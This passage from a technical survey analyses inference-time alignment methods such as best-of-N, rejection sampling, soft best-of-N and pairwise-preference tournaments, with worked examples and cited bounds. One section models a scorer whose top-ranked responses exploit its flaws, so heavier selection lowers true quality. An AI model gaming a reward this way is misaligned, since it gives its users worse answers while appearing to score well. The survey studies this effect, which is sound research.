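Yang and colleagues report close agreement between best-of-N and the tilted policy in some small cases. They generated reference distributions and rewards at random over more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the divergence between the two policies was at most 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The way they define reward may explain the first result, which they call striking. Their reward is the logarithm of a second random probability distribution. If that distribution came from uniform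 random numbers, log F is a linear function of the reward, which is the special case in which the two policies coincide. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* calculates how close they are in this case when the outputs are discrete. With d equally likely outputs, the divergence is about N/(8(N − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for N = 10 and d = 100. The two policies may be further apart with other rewards.

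### Similar curves, different policies

A policy that almost matches the optimal policy on a trade-off curve must also be close to it in KL divergence. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy drifts no further than the optimal one and its expected reward is lower by ε, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β. For win rate, the bound is c times the shortfall in win rate. For best-of-2, that bound is 2.29 × 0.0092, or about 0.021 nats.

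But policies can still differ visibly when the KL divergence is small. Beirami and colleagues show this with their three-response model, plotting each policy as a point in a triangle. The families of policies follow clearly different paths in the triangle, even though best-of-N and the optimal policy nearly coincide on a plot of win rate against KL divergence.

The difference is easy to calculate at N = 2, where the KL is 0.145 nats:

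| | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 9.0% | 72.0% | 19.0% | 62.6% |
| Optimal policy | 11.6% | 64.5% | 23.9% | 63.2% |

The two policies' probabilities for the middle response differ by more than seven percentage points, but their win rates differ by only about half a point. The optimal policy puts more weight on both the best and the worst responses, and these changes largely cancel out in the win rate. This is typical near an optimum, where a small departure in any permitted direction lowers the objective very little. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.013 nats because KL grows with the square of small differences in probability.

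A designer who only needs a good win rate for a given drift can therefore treat the policies as interchangeable, but they may differ in how often they give a particular answer.

Gui and colleagues' curve is still an upper bound when responses are discrete. Any policy over discrete responses can be represented as a continuous policy on the interval from 0 to 1, where each response has its own segment and the density ratio is constant within it. Both policies have the same win rate and KL divergence. In the three-response model, even the optimal policy's win rate is below the bound, which is about 65% at this drift. Beirami and colleagues conjecture a tighter bound for best-of-N. They propose that its trade-off on discrete responses is never better than the one given by the continuous formulas, which are N/(N + 1) for win rate and log N − (N − 1)/N for KL divergence.

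### Drawing until a response passes

A system can set a minimum score instead of fixing the number of draws. It draws responses one at a time until one reaches that score, then returns that response. Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat.

Let w be the probability that a reference response passes. The resulting policy is the reference model restricted to passing responses, so each of these becomes 1/w times as likely and every other response has probability zero. The logarithm of the density ratio is the same for every returned response, which gives

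KL = log(1/w)

The opponent's response fails the threshold with probability 1 − w, and then threshold sampling always wins. If the opponent's response passes, both responses come from the same distribution and each side wins half the time. The win rate is therefore

1 − w/2

Threshold sampling matches the drift of best-of-8 when w, the fraction of responses that pass, is about 0.30. Its win rate is then 85.0%, compared with 88.9% for best-of-8. The win rates are 58.8% and 66.7% at the drift of best-of-2, and 97.9% and 98.5% at the drift of best-of-64. When N is large, threshold sampling loses about 36% more often than best-of-N with the same drift. It does worse because it raises the probability of every passing response by the same factor, whereas the optimal policy keeps favouring better responses all the way up the ranking.

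Threshold sampling looks better when the methods are compared by number of draws. It needs 1/w draws on average, so matching the drift of best-of-8 takes an average of 3.3. With an average of eight draws, it wins 93.75% of the time, nearly five percentage points more than best-of-8, but its KL divergence is 2.08 nats instead of 1.20. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is better for limiting drift and threshold sampling is better for raising reward on a fixed compute budget. They leave open how to combine the two.

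Threshold sampling is also optimal when the designer limits the largest density ratio instead of the KL divergence. It is the limit of Zhang and colleagues' formula as α grows, because the exponent 1/(α − 1) falls to zero and every response above the threshold gets the same ratio.

In practice, the threshold is hard to choose. Half of the responses to an easy prompt may pass a threshold that only one in 1,000 responses to a hard prompt passes. On the hard prompt, the system would need 1,000 draws on average and drift by 6.9 nats. If no response can pass, it never stops. However, the drift is easy to estimate without access to the model's probabilities. If the system accepts its Mth draw, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. This estimate is zero if the system accepts the first draw and 1.83 nats if it accepts the fourth.

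### An imperfect scorer and other goals

All the win rates above use the scorer's ranking to decide which response wins, so the optimal policy is optimal only by that ranking, which may be wrong. Suppose true quality at score quantile F is F − F¹⁰, so that it rises with the score over most of the range but falls sharply near the top, where responses exploit flaws in the scorer. The average true quality under best-of-N is then 0.41 at N = 1, peaks at 0.52 at N = 3 and falls to 0.12 at N = 64. Gui and colleagues' optimal policy also averages 0.12 at the same drift as best-of-64.

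If true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls afterwards, average quality either moves in one direction as N rises or turns exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. For example, if true quality is 1 between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the score and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.30 at N = 3, 0.03 at N = 30 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it turns twice.

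The selection method may matter less than the quality of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares best-of-N with exponential tilting, using learned reward models for both and a separate "gold" reward to represent true quality. The tilted policy reweights a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. With both methods, the gain in gold reward from more data grows as the square root of the logarithm of the comparison budget.

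Near-optimality for win rate also does not carry over to expected reward. Suppose the reference model writes an exceptional response once in a million attempts. Best-of-2 returns it at most twice in a million. A policy that returns it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. This policy's win rate is 50.5%, but if the exceptional response is worth a million points, its expected reward is about 5,000 times that of best-of-2. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that when the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For the tails they study, the expected reward of best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N.

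This is a weakness if the million points reflect real quality, because best-of-N misses nearly all of them. If they are a scoring error, missing them avoids a serious failure. Zhang and colleagues note that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they create the heavy tails in some of their experiments artificially.

KL divergence may be a poor measure of what the designer wants to preserve. In Gui and colleagues' experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, some models trained by other methods reached win rates similar to those of their model trained to imitate best-of-8, but wrote responses nearly twice as long. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this difference well. Gui and colleagues see this as an advantage for best-of-N, which limits drift without estimating it and so cannot exploit errors in the estimate.

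The optimum also changes with the opponent. Against a stronger model, a response's value is its chance of beating that model, which may be close to zero unless the response ranks near the top of the reference model's outputs. The best policy for a given drift then tilts the reference model by this chance instead of by the response's quantile, and best-of-N is no longer guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the optimum.

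## How many samples it takes to reproduce a chosen target policy

Best-of-N comes close to the best win rate for how far it drifts from the reference model, but a designer may want the answers to follow a particular target policy, such as the tilted policy. One reason is that, with β fixed, the tilted policy keeps returning many different answers, while best-of-N concentrates on fewer as N grows. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) also cites evidence that methods designed for sampling make better use of an imperfect scorer of unfinished answers than methods that search for the highest score. The number of draws needed to reproduce the target policy depends on how much more often it returns each response than the reference model does.

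### Accepting and rejecting draws

John von Neumann described the standard method, rejection sampling, in 1951. Many papers use this name for best-of-N, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, but the procedures differ. Rejection sampling doesn't compare the draws with one another. It judges each one separately by w(y), the density ratio of response y under the target. If w(y) never exceeds M, the steps are:

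1. Draw a response y from the reference model.
2. Return y with probability w(y)/M.
3. Otherwise discard y and draw again, up to N draws in total.
4. If none of the N draws passes, return a fresh draw from the reference model.

The probability that a draw produces y and is accepted is π_ref(y) × w(y)/M, which equals π(y)/M. Summing over all responses gives an acceptance probability of 1/M per draw, which is the same for any target with a given M. Dividing π(y)/M by 1/M gives π(y), so an accepted response follows the target distribution exactly.

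All N draws are rejected with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. For M = 20, this probability is 1% at N = 90 and 0.1% at N = 135. The procedure stops at the first acceptance, so it uses about 20 draws on average. With N = 90, its output is a mixture of 99% target policy and 1% reference model. The fresh draw in step 4 makes this mixture exact. The fresh draw follows the version in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, where the procedure is mainly an intermediate step in the analysis. Threshold sampling is the special case where every acceptance probability is 0 or 1.

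Sampling from the tilted policy doesn't require knowing the normalising constant Z, because the acceptance probability is exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score. A strong tilt can require many samples. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, M can be as high as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies the same rule at each step of a model that generates its output in stages, and concludes that strong alignment is computationally infeasible this way.

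### Coverage and the excess mass E_M

If the largest density ratio is too high to afford, the designer can choose a smaller M and accept each draw with probability min(w(y)/M, 1). Responses with a ratio above M then always pass, but they still come up too rarely. The excess mass measures how much of the target's probability lies beyond this cap:

E_M = sum over y of π_ref(y) × max(w(y) − M, 0)

The accepted responses differ from the target by at most E_M in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities two policies assign to the same set of responses. The chance of accepting a draw falls slightly, from 1/M to (1 − E_M)/M. Raising M brings the accepted responses closer to the target but requires more draws.

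No other way of choosing among the draws can do much better. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, consider every rule that picks one of N independent draws, including rules that use perfect knowledge of the target. Like best-of-N, none of these rules can make a response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the target probability of a response is above that limit, the rule's probability falls short by at least the excess. Summed over all responses, the excess is E_N, so the total variation error is at least E_N.

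Capped rejection sampling nearly reaches this limit when N is a few times M. The number of draws needed is therefore, up to a logarithmic factor, the M at which E_M falls to the error the designer will tolerate.

The imaginary chatbot always gives answer B, which the reference model writes once in 50 attempts. B has a density ratio of 50, so E_20 = (50 − 20)/50 = 0.6. With 20 draws, every selection rule misses the target by at least 60 percentage points. The smallest achievable gap is actually 67 points, because B appears in only 33% of batches of 20.

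Coverage summarises the same ratios in one number:

C = sum over y of π(y) × w(y)

By Markov's inequality, the target puts at most C/M of its probability on responses with a ratio of M or more, so E_M is at most C/M. Setting M = C/ε therefore keeps the excess mass at or below ε. For the chatbot that always gives B, C is 50, so this rule gives M = 1,000 for an error of 5%. That is more than necessary, since no ratio exceeds 50 and about 150 draws are enough. Sriraman and Block use the word "coverage" differently, for the target's probability of responses with a ratio of at least M, which is also never smaller than E_M.

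KL divergence is a worse guide to the number of draws. Block and Polyanskiy show that about exp(KL/ε) draws are enough for an error of ε, and that some targets need nearly that many. For a KL divergence of 1.204 nats and an error of 10%, the expression gives about 170,000 draws. Best-of-8 has this divergence when no responses tie, yet eight draws reproduce it exactly. The larger number applies to targets that put some of their probability on responses the reference policy produces extremely rarely.

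For example, a policy that returns a response 1% of the time when the reference model returns it once in a million draws, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a drift of only 0.08 nats but a coverage of about 101. A single reference draw is within one percentage point of this policy in total variation, but halving that error takes about 5,000 draws. Whether the one-point error matters depends on how valuable the rare response is.

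### Responses that selection cannot recover

Selection can only return a response that the reference model has generated. If the target gives 5% of its probability to responses that the reference model never produces, the error stays at 5% or more, however large N is. Block and Polyanskiy prove that this can happen even when some common measures of the distance between the two policies are finite.

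A tiny positive probability under the reference model is almost as bad as zero. Suppose the target policy returns a particular proof half the time, but the reference model writes it once in 10¹² attempts. With a million samples, best-of-N returns the proof with probability at most one in a million, whatever the selection rule. The designer would have to change the prompt or the reference model.

Matching only the target's quality can take far fewer draws than matching its distribution. Given the same N draws, best-of-N scores at least as high as rejection sampling because it always picks the highest-scoring draw. In the worst case, however, matching quality takes about as many draws as matching the distribution. Sriraman and Block show that, even with a perfect scorer and a target whose density ratios never exceed M, some problems require roughly M draws to come close to the target's win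 rate.

Best-of-100 can have a much lower win rate than the target policy, for example if one response in 1,000 is correct and all the others are equally bad. A target that always returns the correct response wins 99.95% of the time against the reference model. Best-of-100 finds the correct response in fewer than 10% of batches, so its win rate is 54.7%.

### Soft best-of-N

Rejection sampling for the tilted policy requires an upper limit on the score. Soft best-of-N, which picks among the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/β), does not. To see why this approximates the tilted policy, write its probability of returning y as

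π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) × average of [1 / (mean of exp(r/β) over the N candidates)]

where the N candidates are y and N − 1 fresh draws. The tilted policy has the true constant Z in place of the mean over the candidates. As N grows, the mean approaches Z. For small N, a high-scoring response raises the mean that it is divided by, so soft best-of-N returns the best responses less often than the tilted policy does.

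*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence from the tilted policy to soft best-of-N is at most

log(1 + (C − 1)/N)

where C is the coverage of the tilted policy. (The paper writes C − 1 as a squared coefficient of variation.) The bound shrinks as 1/N, and its size depends heavily on β. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. To guarantee a divergence of 0.1 nats, the designer needs 14 draws at β = 0.5 but about 55,000 at β = 0.1. With N fixed, the guarantee disappears as β approaches zero.

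The paper also uses a two-response example to argue that no rate faster than 1/N is possible in general, but direct calculation contradicts this. Suppose the two responses are equally likely and the tilted policy favours the better one by 3 to 1. The paper's formula gives a divergence of 0.25 nats at N = 1 and 0.025 at N = 10. The true values are 0.131 and 0.0011, so the divergence falls more than a hundredfold. With the set of responses and β fixed, the divergence falls roughly as 1/N² for large N. The upper bound is still valid, but it can greatly overstate the number of draws needed.

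Fixing β also limits the drift. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that with scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the reference model is at most

log[N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−1/β))]

This never exceeds 1/β, however large N becomes. At β = 0.5 the limit is 2 nats, whereas the drift of plain best-of-N is more than 3 nats at N = 64 if no responses tie.

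### What exponential noise changes

Soft best-of-N can also be implemented by dividing each candidate's score by β, adding independent Gumbel noise to each result, and returning the candidate with the highest total. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) replaces the Gumbel noise with exponential noise of mean 1, which is never negative. With the same candidates and scores, part of the output then follows the tilted policy exactly, even for finite N.

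The reason is a link with rejection sampling. A candidate's total exceeds r_max/β with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), which is the acceptance probability for the tilted policy. Because exponential noise is memoryless, the amount by which an accepted candidate exceeds this level has the same distribution whatever its score. All accepted candidates are therefore equally likely to have the highest total, so the selected candidate is a random accepted draw. If no candidate exceeds the level, the rule still returns the one with the highest total.

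The output distribution is therefore a mixture of the tilted policy, with weight 1 − (1 − 1/M)^N, and some leftover distribution, where M is the tilted policy's largest density ratio. For M = 20 and N = 90, the weight on the tilted policy is again 99%. Unlike rejection sampling, the rule doesn't require knowing r_max. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who knows r_max can stop drawing at the first acceptance.

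They compare the two soft rules on a three-response example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. The scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, and β is 0.5. The probabilities at N = 10 work out as follows:

| Policy | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 75.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Tilted policy (target) | 59.1% | 21.2% | 19.7% |
| Soft best-of-10 | 62.6% | 21.8% | 15.5% |
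| Exponential-noise best-of-10 | 59.9% | 21.5% | 18.6% |
| Plain best-of-10 | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.1% |

The KL divergence from the target is 0.0062 nats for soft best-of-10 and 0.00036 for the exponential version. Plain best-of-10 gives the middle response more than half the probability because that response outranks the worst one, even though their scores are close. Changing N doesn't solve this. Best-of-4 returns the best response 18.5% of the time, which is close to the target, but it still returns the middle one 49.8% of the time.

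Liu and colleagues also prove that, for any set of candidates, exponential noise yields an expected score at least as high as soft best-of-N does. As N grows, the expected score rises towards the tilted policy's without exceeding it. A higher expected score is an advantage only if the scorer is reliable enough for the tilted policy to be worth reproducing.

The error of the exponential version shrinks exponentially with N, at a rate set by the largest density ratio, M. If M is 10,000, 64 draws put only 0.6% of the weight on the tilted policy. The method wastes fewer draws than soft best-of-N but is still subject to the lower bound set by E_M.

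### Long responses

Density ratios multiply along a response. In the earlier simple model, which writes m independent tokens and sums their rewards, the tilted policy also treats each token independently, so if the coverage for one token is C, the coverage for the whole response is C^m. With C = 1.1, C^m is about 14,000 for 100 tokens and 5 × 10²⁰ for 500. The largest density ratio also grows exponentially with length, so exponential noise has the same problem.

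*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reaches the same conclusion about exponential growth, but its formula for the number of draws is wrong because it raises C − 1, rather than C, to the power m. For a weak tilt, the formula therefore implies that longer responses need fewer draws.

Even without a specific target distribution, selecting among whole responses becomes inefficient as they get longer. If each token's reward lies between 0 and 1 and a response's score is the average over its tokens, nearly all long responses score close to the mean. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that a response of m tokens beats the mean by at least ε at e^(−2mε²). For a gain of 0.1, best-of-N may need only a few draws at 100 tokens, but it needs roughly 22,000 at 500.

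Selecting one token at a time avoids this growth. If half of the possible tokens earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, drawing two candidates for each position and keeping the better one raises the average reward per token from 0.5 to 0.75 at any length. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes the corresponding form of rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects each token before moving on to the next. These methods need a scorer that can judge unfinished text, and they must run it at every step. The calculation also overstates their benefit because it treats tokens as independent. In real text, a token that looks good early on may lead to a bad answer.

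### Which β matches plain best-of-N

Increasing N brings both soft rules closer to a fixed tilted policy. Plain best-of-N instead keeps shifting towards the highest-scoring responses, so for any given β it eventually favours them more strongly than the tilted policy does. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) estimate which β plain best-of-N roughly matches at each N.

Suppose the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting by exp(r/β) moves the mean to μ + σ²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The highest of N scores is typically near μ + σ·a(N), where

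a(N) = √(2 log N) − (log log N + log 4π) / (2√(2 log N))

Setting the two locations equal gives β = σ/a(N), which is about 0.46σ at N = 64, 0.32σ at N = 1,000 and 0.21σ at N = 1,000,000. For a tilted target policy with β = 0.46σ, typical scores from best-of-64 match the target's, but those from best-of-1,000 are about 0.9σ too high.

The match depends on strong assumptions, including that each response has its own score and that N is large. In Faria and Smith's simulations, the approximate distribution of the maximum fits well from about N = 32. They model the scores as a mixture of two normal distributions, which they found reasonable for their models, and keep only the component that dominates the upper tail. N then stands for the expected number of draws from that component, and σ for its standard deviation. Since σ varies between prompts, the matching β does too, even if N stays the same.

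At β = 0.46σ, the tilted policy and best-of-64 have the same most likely score, but their score distributions differ. The tilted policy's scores keep a standard deviation of σ, compared with about 0.45σ for best-of-64. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 2.4 nats for the tilted policy and 3.2 for best-of-64. Matching the KL divergence instead would require a β of about 0.40σ.

Faria and Smith propose a different method, QAlign, for reaching a fixed tilted policy. It starts with one response, picks a random position in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It accepts the new version with probability

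min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × old length/new length)

and otherwise keeps the old one. Repeating this many times produces responses that follow the tilted policy, whatever the starting point. Block and Polyanskiy's lower bound doesn't apply because the draws are not independent, and each rewrite can build on a good opening. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and successive versions share their opening text, which slows the search for very different answers.

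## Limits when the judge compares pairs of responses

The win-rate formulas for best-of-N assume that every response has a true reward and that the response with the higher reward always wins. Neither assumption has to hold for a preference oracle. The better response can lose some comparisons, and preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Both possibilities limit what a win rate can show and affect which response a system should return.

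### When the better response sometimes loses

Suppose the reference model writes a good response and a bad one equally often, and 70% of people prefer the good one. A policy that always returns the good response meets another good one half the time, which counts as a tie, and a bad one the other half. Its win rate against the reference model is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6

If everyone preferred the good response, the win rate would be 75%. With a scorer that always ranks the good response higher, best-of-N has a win rate of 0.6 − 0.2/2^N, which is 58.75% at N = 4 and stays below 60% for any number of samples.

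Let a(y) be the probability that response y beats a random response from the reference model. A policy's win rate is the average of a(y) over its responses, so it can't exceed the highest value of a(y). If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and no response's reward is more than one point above another's, that value is at most about 73%, even though N/(N + 1) approaches 1 as N grows. A win rate of 60% could therefore mean that selection often fails, or that it works perfectly on prompts where people disagree.

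Noise also weakens the selection itself. Zhang and Ranganath derive the win rate of a model that perfectly imitates the preferred response in each pair of reference samples. Its output has the same distribution as drawing two responses, asking one person to choose, and keeping the winner. The winner is y with probability 2·π_ref(y)·a(y), so the win rate is twice the average of a² under the reference model. Since a averages one half there, this equals

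0.5 + 2 × (variance of a)

If the better response always wins and there are no ties, a is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12. The formula then gives a win rate of two thirds, the usual figure for best-of-2. In the 70% example, a is either 0.6 or 0.4, its variance is 0.01, and the win rate is only 52%. A system with access to the preference probability, instead of a single verdict, can keep the good response whenever it draws one, which raises the win rate to 55%.

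### Preferences that run in a circle

Munos and colleagues used a three-group example to show that a population's preferences can form a cycle even when each person ranks all the responses consistently. Suppose a prompt asks for a dinner suggestion, and the model can suggest curry, salad or an omelette. A third of people rank them in that order. Another third rank salad first, then the omelette, then curry, and the rest rank the omelette first, then curry, then salad. Two thirds of people therefore prefer curry to salad, two thirds prefer salad to the omelette, and two thirds prefer the omelette to curry.

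The win rate against the reference model cannot reveal the cycle. If the model suggests the three dishes equally often, each dish has a win rate of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or exactly one half, and so does every policy. A policy that always suggests curry therefore has the same win rate as an even mixture of all three, although the omelette beats curry two times in three and no policy beats the mixture more than half the time.

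If the reference model favours one dish, suggesting whatever beats that dish raises the win rate. When the model suggests salad half the time, and curry and the omelette a quarter of the time each, always suggesting curry has a win rate of 54%. People's preferences have not changed, and curry still loses to the omelette.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair of responses is exactly tied, some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. When there is a cycle, more comparison data or a larger reward model therefore can't produce such a function. They also show that the responses in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle themselves, so checking every group of three is enough to find out whether there is a cycle.

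Language models can produce cycles when they act as the judge. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several consistent orderings, much like the three groups of diners. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes measuring the degree of non-transitivity because counting cycles is crude. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, the count is the same whether it gives A a 49% chance against C or no chance at all. The degree matters for a selection rule because weak cycles do little harm. If every preference in a cycle is 51%, a policy that always returns the same response loses to its strongest opponent only 51% of the time.

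### Other opponents

A policy with a higher win rate against the reference model can still lose to a policy with a lower one, even if every response has a true reward and the better response always wins. Suppose policy A always returns a response from the 60th percentile of the reference model's ranking, while policy B returns the best response 55% of the time and the worst one 45% of the time. A wins 60% of comparisons against the reference model and B wins about 55%, but B beats A 55% of the time.

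This reversal can't happen to a policy that always returns the highest-reward response. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under Bradley-Terry, such a policy has the highest possible win rate against every opponent. A policy that must stay close to the reference model usually has a lower win rate, so its results may depend on the opponent.

Sriraman and Block prove a guarantee for best-of-N against an arbitrary opponent, such as the strong fixed model on a leaderboard. They assume that no response is more than L times as likely under the opponent as under the reference model. Let ε be the reward model's error rate on random pairs of reference responses. The amount by which best-of-N's win rate against this opponent falls short of a comparator policy's is at most a constant times

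L · N · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M, where M = N/log(1/ε)

E_M is the comparator's excess mass above a density ratio of M. The factor L·N appears because, relative to the reference model, best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely and the opponent makes a response at most L times as likely. A pair that the reward model misranks can therefore appear up to L·N times as often as it does when both responses are sampled from the reference model.

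With ε = 0.001 and N = 16, the error term is about 0.11 when the reference model is the opponent, and 1.1 when L is 10. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so an error term of 1.1 guarantees nothing. L is likely to be far larger than 10 when the opponent is a strong chatbot, because the density ratios of individual tokens multiply over a response. Sriraman and Block do not settle whether the factor L is necessary. The bound also limits only how far best-of-N's win rate can fall below the comparator's, so both could lose to the opponent nearly every time without violating it.

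One alternative to best-of-N returns a random candidate from the top 1/M by score. Against the reference model, the error from using a finite number of draws, N, shrinks as 1/N. Against an arbitrary opponent, the proven bound is only √(M/N), because the opponent's responses may cluster around the cutoff, where a small sampling error changes many results. Ignoring constants, reducing this term to 0.1 with M = 8 takes 10 draws against the reference model and 800 against an arbitrary opponent.

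All of these results assume a true reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. With a general preference oracle, preferences can be cyclic, so the designer first has to decide what counts as the best response.

### Condorcet, Borda and Nash

Suppose five labellers rank the three dishes. Two rank curry first, then salad, then the omelette. The other three rank the omelette first, then curry, then salad. Liu and colleagues use this pattern to show how reasonable definitions of "best" can disagree. Each entry below is the share of labellers who prefer the row's dish to the column's, and the last column is the win rate against a reference model that suggests all three equally often.

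| | Curry | Salad | Omelette | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 50% | 100% | 40% | 63.3% |
| Salad | 0% | 50% | 40% | 30.0% |
| Omelette | 60% | 60% | 50% | 56.7% |

In this example, the omelette is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. Curry is the Borda winner, the response with the highest average preference. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these comparisons also scores curry highest, so best-of-N with a large N will nearly always return it. Curry has the best win rate against the reference model, but it loses to the omelette 60% of the time.

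The Borda winner depends on what else the model writes. Curry has a higher win rate than the omelette only if the reference model suggests salad more than 20% of the time. Nobody ranks salad first, but it raises curry's win rate because everyone prefers curry to salad.

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two responses are exactly tied, always returning a single response is a Nash equilibrium if and only if that response is the Condorcet winner, and that the equilibrium is then unique. In this table, the equilibrium policy always suggests the omelette, even though two of the five labellers rank it last.

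The equilibrium becomes a mixture when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose that in a larger population 35% of people rank curry, salad, omelette, 45% rank omelette, curry, salad, and the remaining 20% rank salad, omelette, curry. The preferences now form a cycle:

| | Curry | Salad | Omelette | Average | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 50% | 80% | 35% | 55.0% | 10% |
| Salad | 20% | 50% | 55% | 41.7% | 30% |
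| Omelette | 65% | 45% | 50% | 53.3% | 60% |

In a cycle of three, each dish's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Curry's win over salad has the largest margin, 30 points above an even split, so the omelette gets the most weight. Each dish wins half the time against this mixture. Curry is the Borda winner, but it gets the smallest weight because the omelette, which beats it, is so common in the mixture.

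On average, no alternative beats the mixture in pairwise comparisons, but each user still receives one response, and for any response there is another that most people would have preferred. Liu and colleagues value mixing because it keeps minority preferences in the output, but this benefit disappears whenever a Condorcet winner exists.

Repeating best-of-N does not avoid the problem. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeatedly applying best-of-N to its own output leads to a Nash equilibrium. However, the paper derives the preferences from a reward model, so the equilibrium is that model's top-scoring response, which would be curry with the five labellers' fitted rewards.

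### How often a Condorcet winner exists

If three labellers each rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of labellers from three upwards, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

A Condorcet winner can exist despite cycles among the other responses, but its probability also falls to zero. With m labellers and n responses, it shrinks as

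n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is 1/√n for three labellers and close to 1/n for a large odd number. Earlier work had established the rate for random rankings with an odd number of labellers. Liu and colleagues extend it to cases where some responses are better than others. In their model, a labeller chooses a favourite with probability proportional to each response's weight, then chooses a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits as n grows.

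This result may reflect the small size of the panels more than the preferences of the population. In this model, the probability that a random labeller ranks response i above response j is the weight of i divided by the combined weight of both. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the population as a whole has no cycles. The cycles come from asking only m people. A preference oracle that reported the population's true probabilities would find a Condorcet winner whenever one response had the largest weight. Real populations can still contain cycles, as the groups of diners do, but the theorem doesn't show that such populations are common.

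The available measurement suggests that Condorcet winners are common in practice. Hosseini and colleagues used a learned preference model to compare every pair of responses in samples of 64 model responses. In 73.8% of the samples, the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner, so the Borda and Nash rules returned the same response. The figure describes the preference model's judgements, which may be more consistent than people's.

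### How many comparisons selection needs

Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 2,016 for N = 64. The judge's verdict may depend on which response comes first, and judging each pair in both orders to account for this doubles the count to 4,032.

A knockout tournament takes only N − 1 comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) arranges candidates in a bracket, so 64 candidates take 63 comparisons in six rounds, and the comparisons within a round can run in parallel. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead shuffles the candidates and compares the best one so far with the next one in line. This also takes 63 comparisons, but they have to run one after another.

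With a consistent judge, a knockout tournament always finds the Condorcet winner if there is one, because that candidate never loses. In a cycle of three, the winner is whichever candidate sits out the first comparison, so shuffling the order gives each dish in the second table a one-third chance of winning. The strongest opponent, curry, beats a dish chosen this way 55% of the time, while the omelette beats the Borda winner 65% of the time.

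Noisy verdicts are a greater problem for knockouts than for all-pairs tournaments. With 64 candidates, a best candidate that has a 70% chance of winning each comparison survives all six knockout rounds only 12% of the time. Comparing all pairs gives every candidate 63 comparisons, so one unlucky verdict matters much less. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) uses both kinds of tournament to choose among proofs and notes how quickly the number of all-pairs comparisons grows.

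A system that compares all pairs can return the candidate with the most wins. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives a condition that guarantees this candidate is acceptable. Suppose some candidates are acceptable and B are not, and the judge is right whenever it compares an acceptable candidate with an unacceptable one. Every acceptable candidate then wins at least B times, while an unacceptable one can beat only the other B − 1. The candidate with the most wins must therefore be acceptable, even if the judge's preferences within each group are wrong or circular.

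Knockouts could also reduce the number of comparisons needed for equilibrium selection. The champion of a 64-response bracket has already beaten six opponents, so 57 more comparisons are enough to check whether it beats all the others. If it does, it is the Condorcet winner and therefore the equilibrium, and finding it takes 120 comparisons instead of 2,016. If it doesn't, the system can compare the remaining pairs. With a Condorcet winner in 73.8% of samples, the average would be about 620 comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues, whose methods compare all pairs, leave the choice of which pairs to query for future work.

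### Two ways to solve the game

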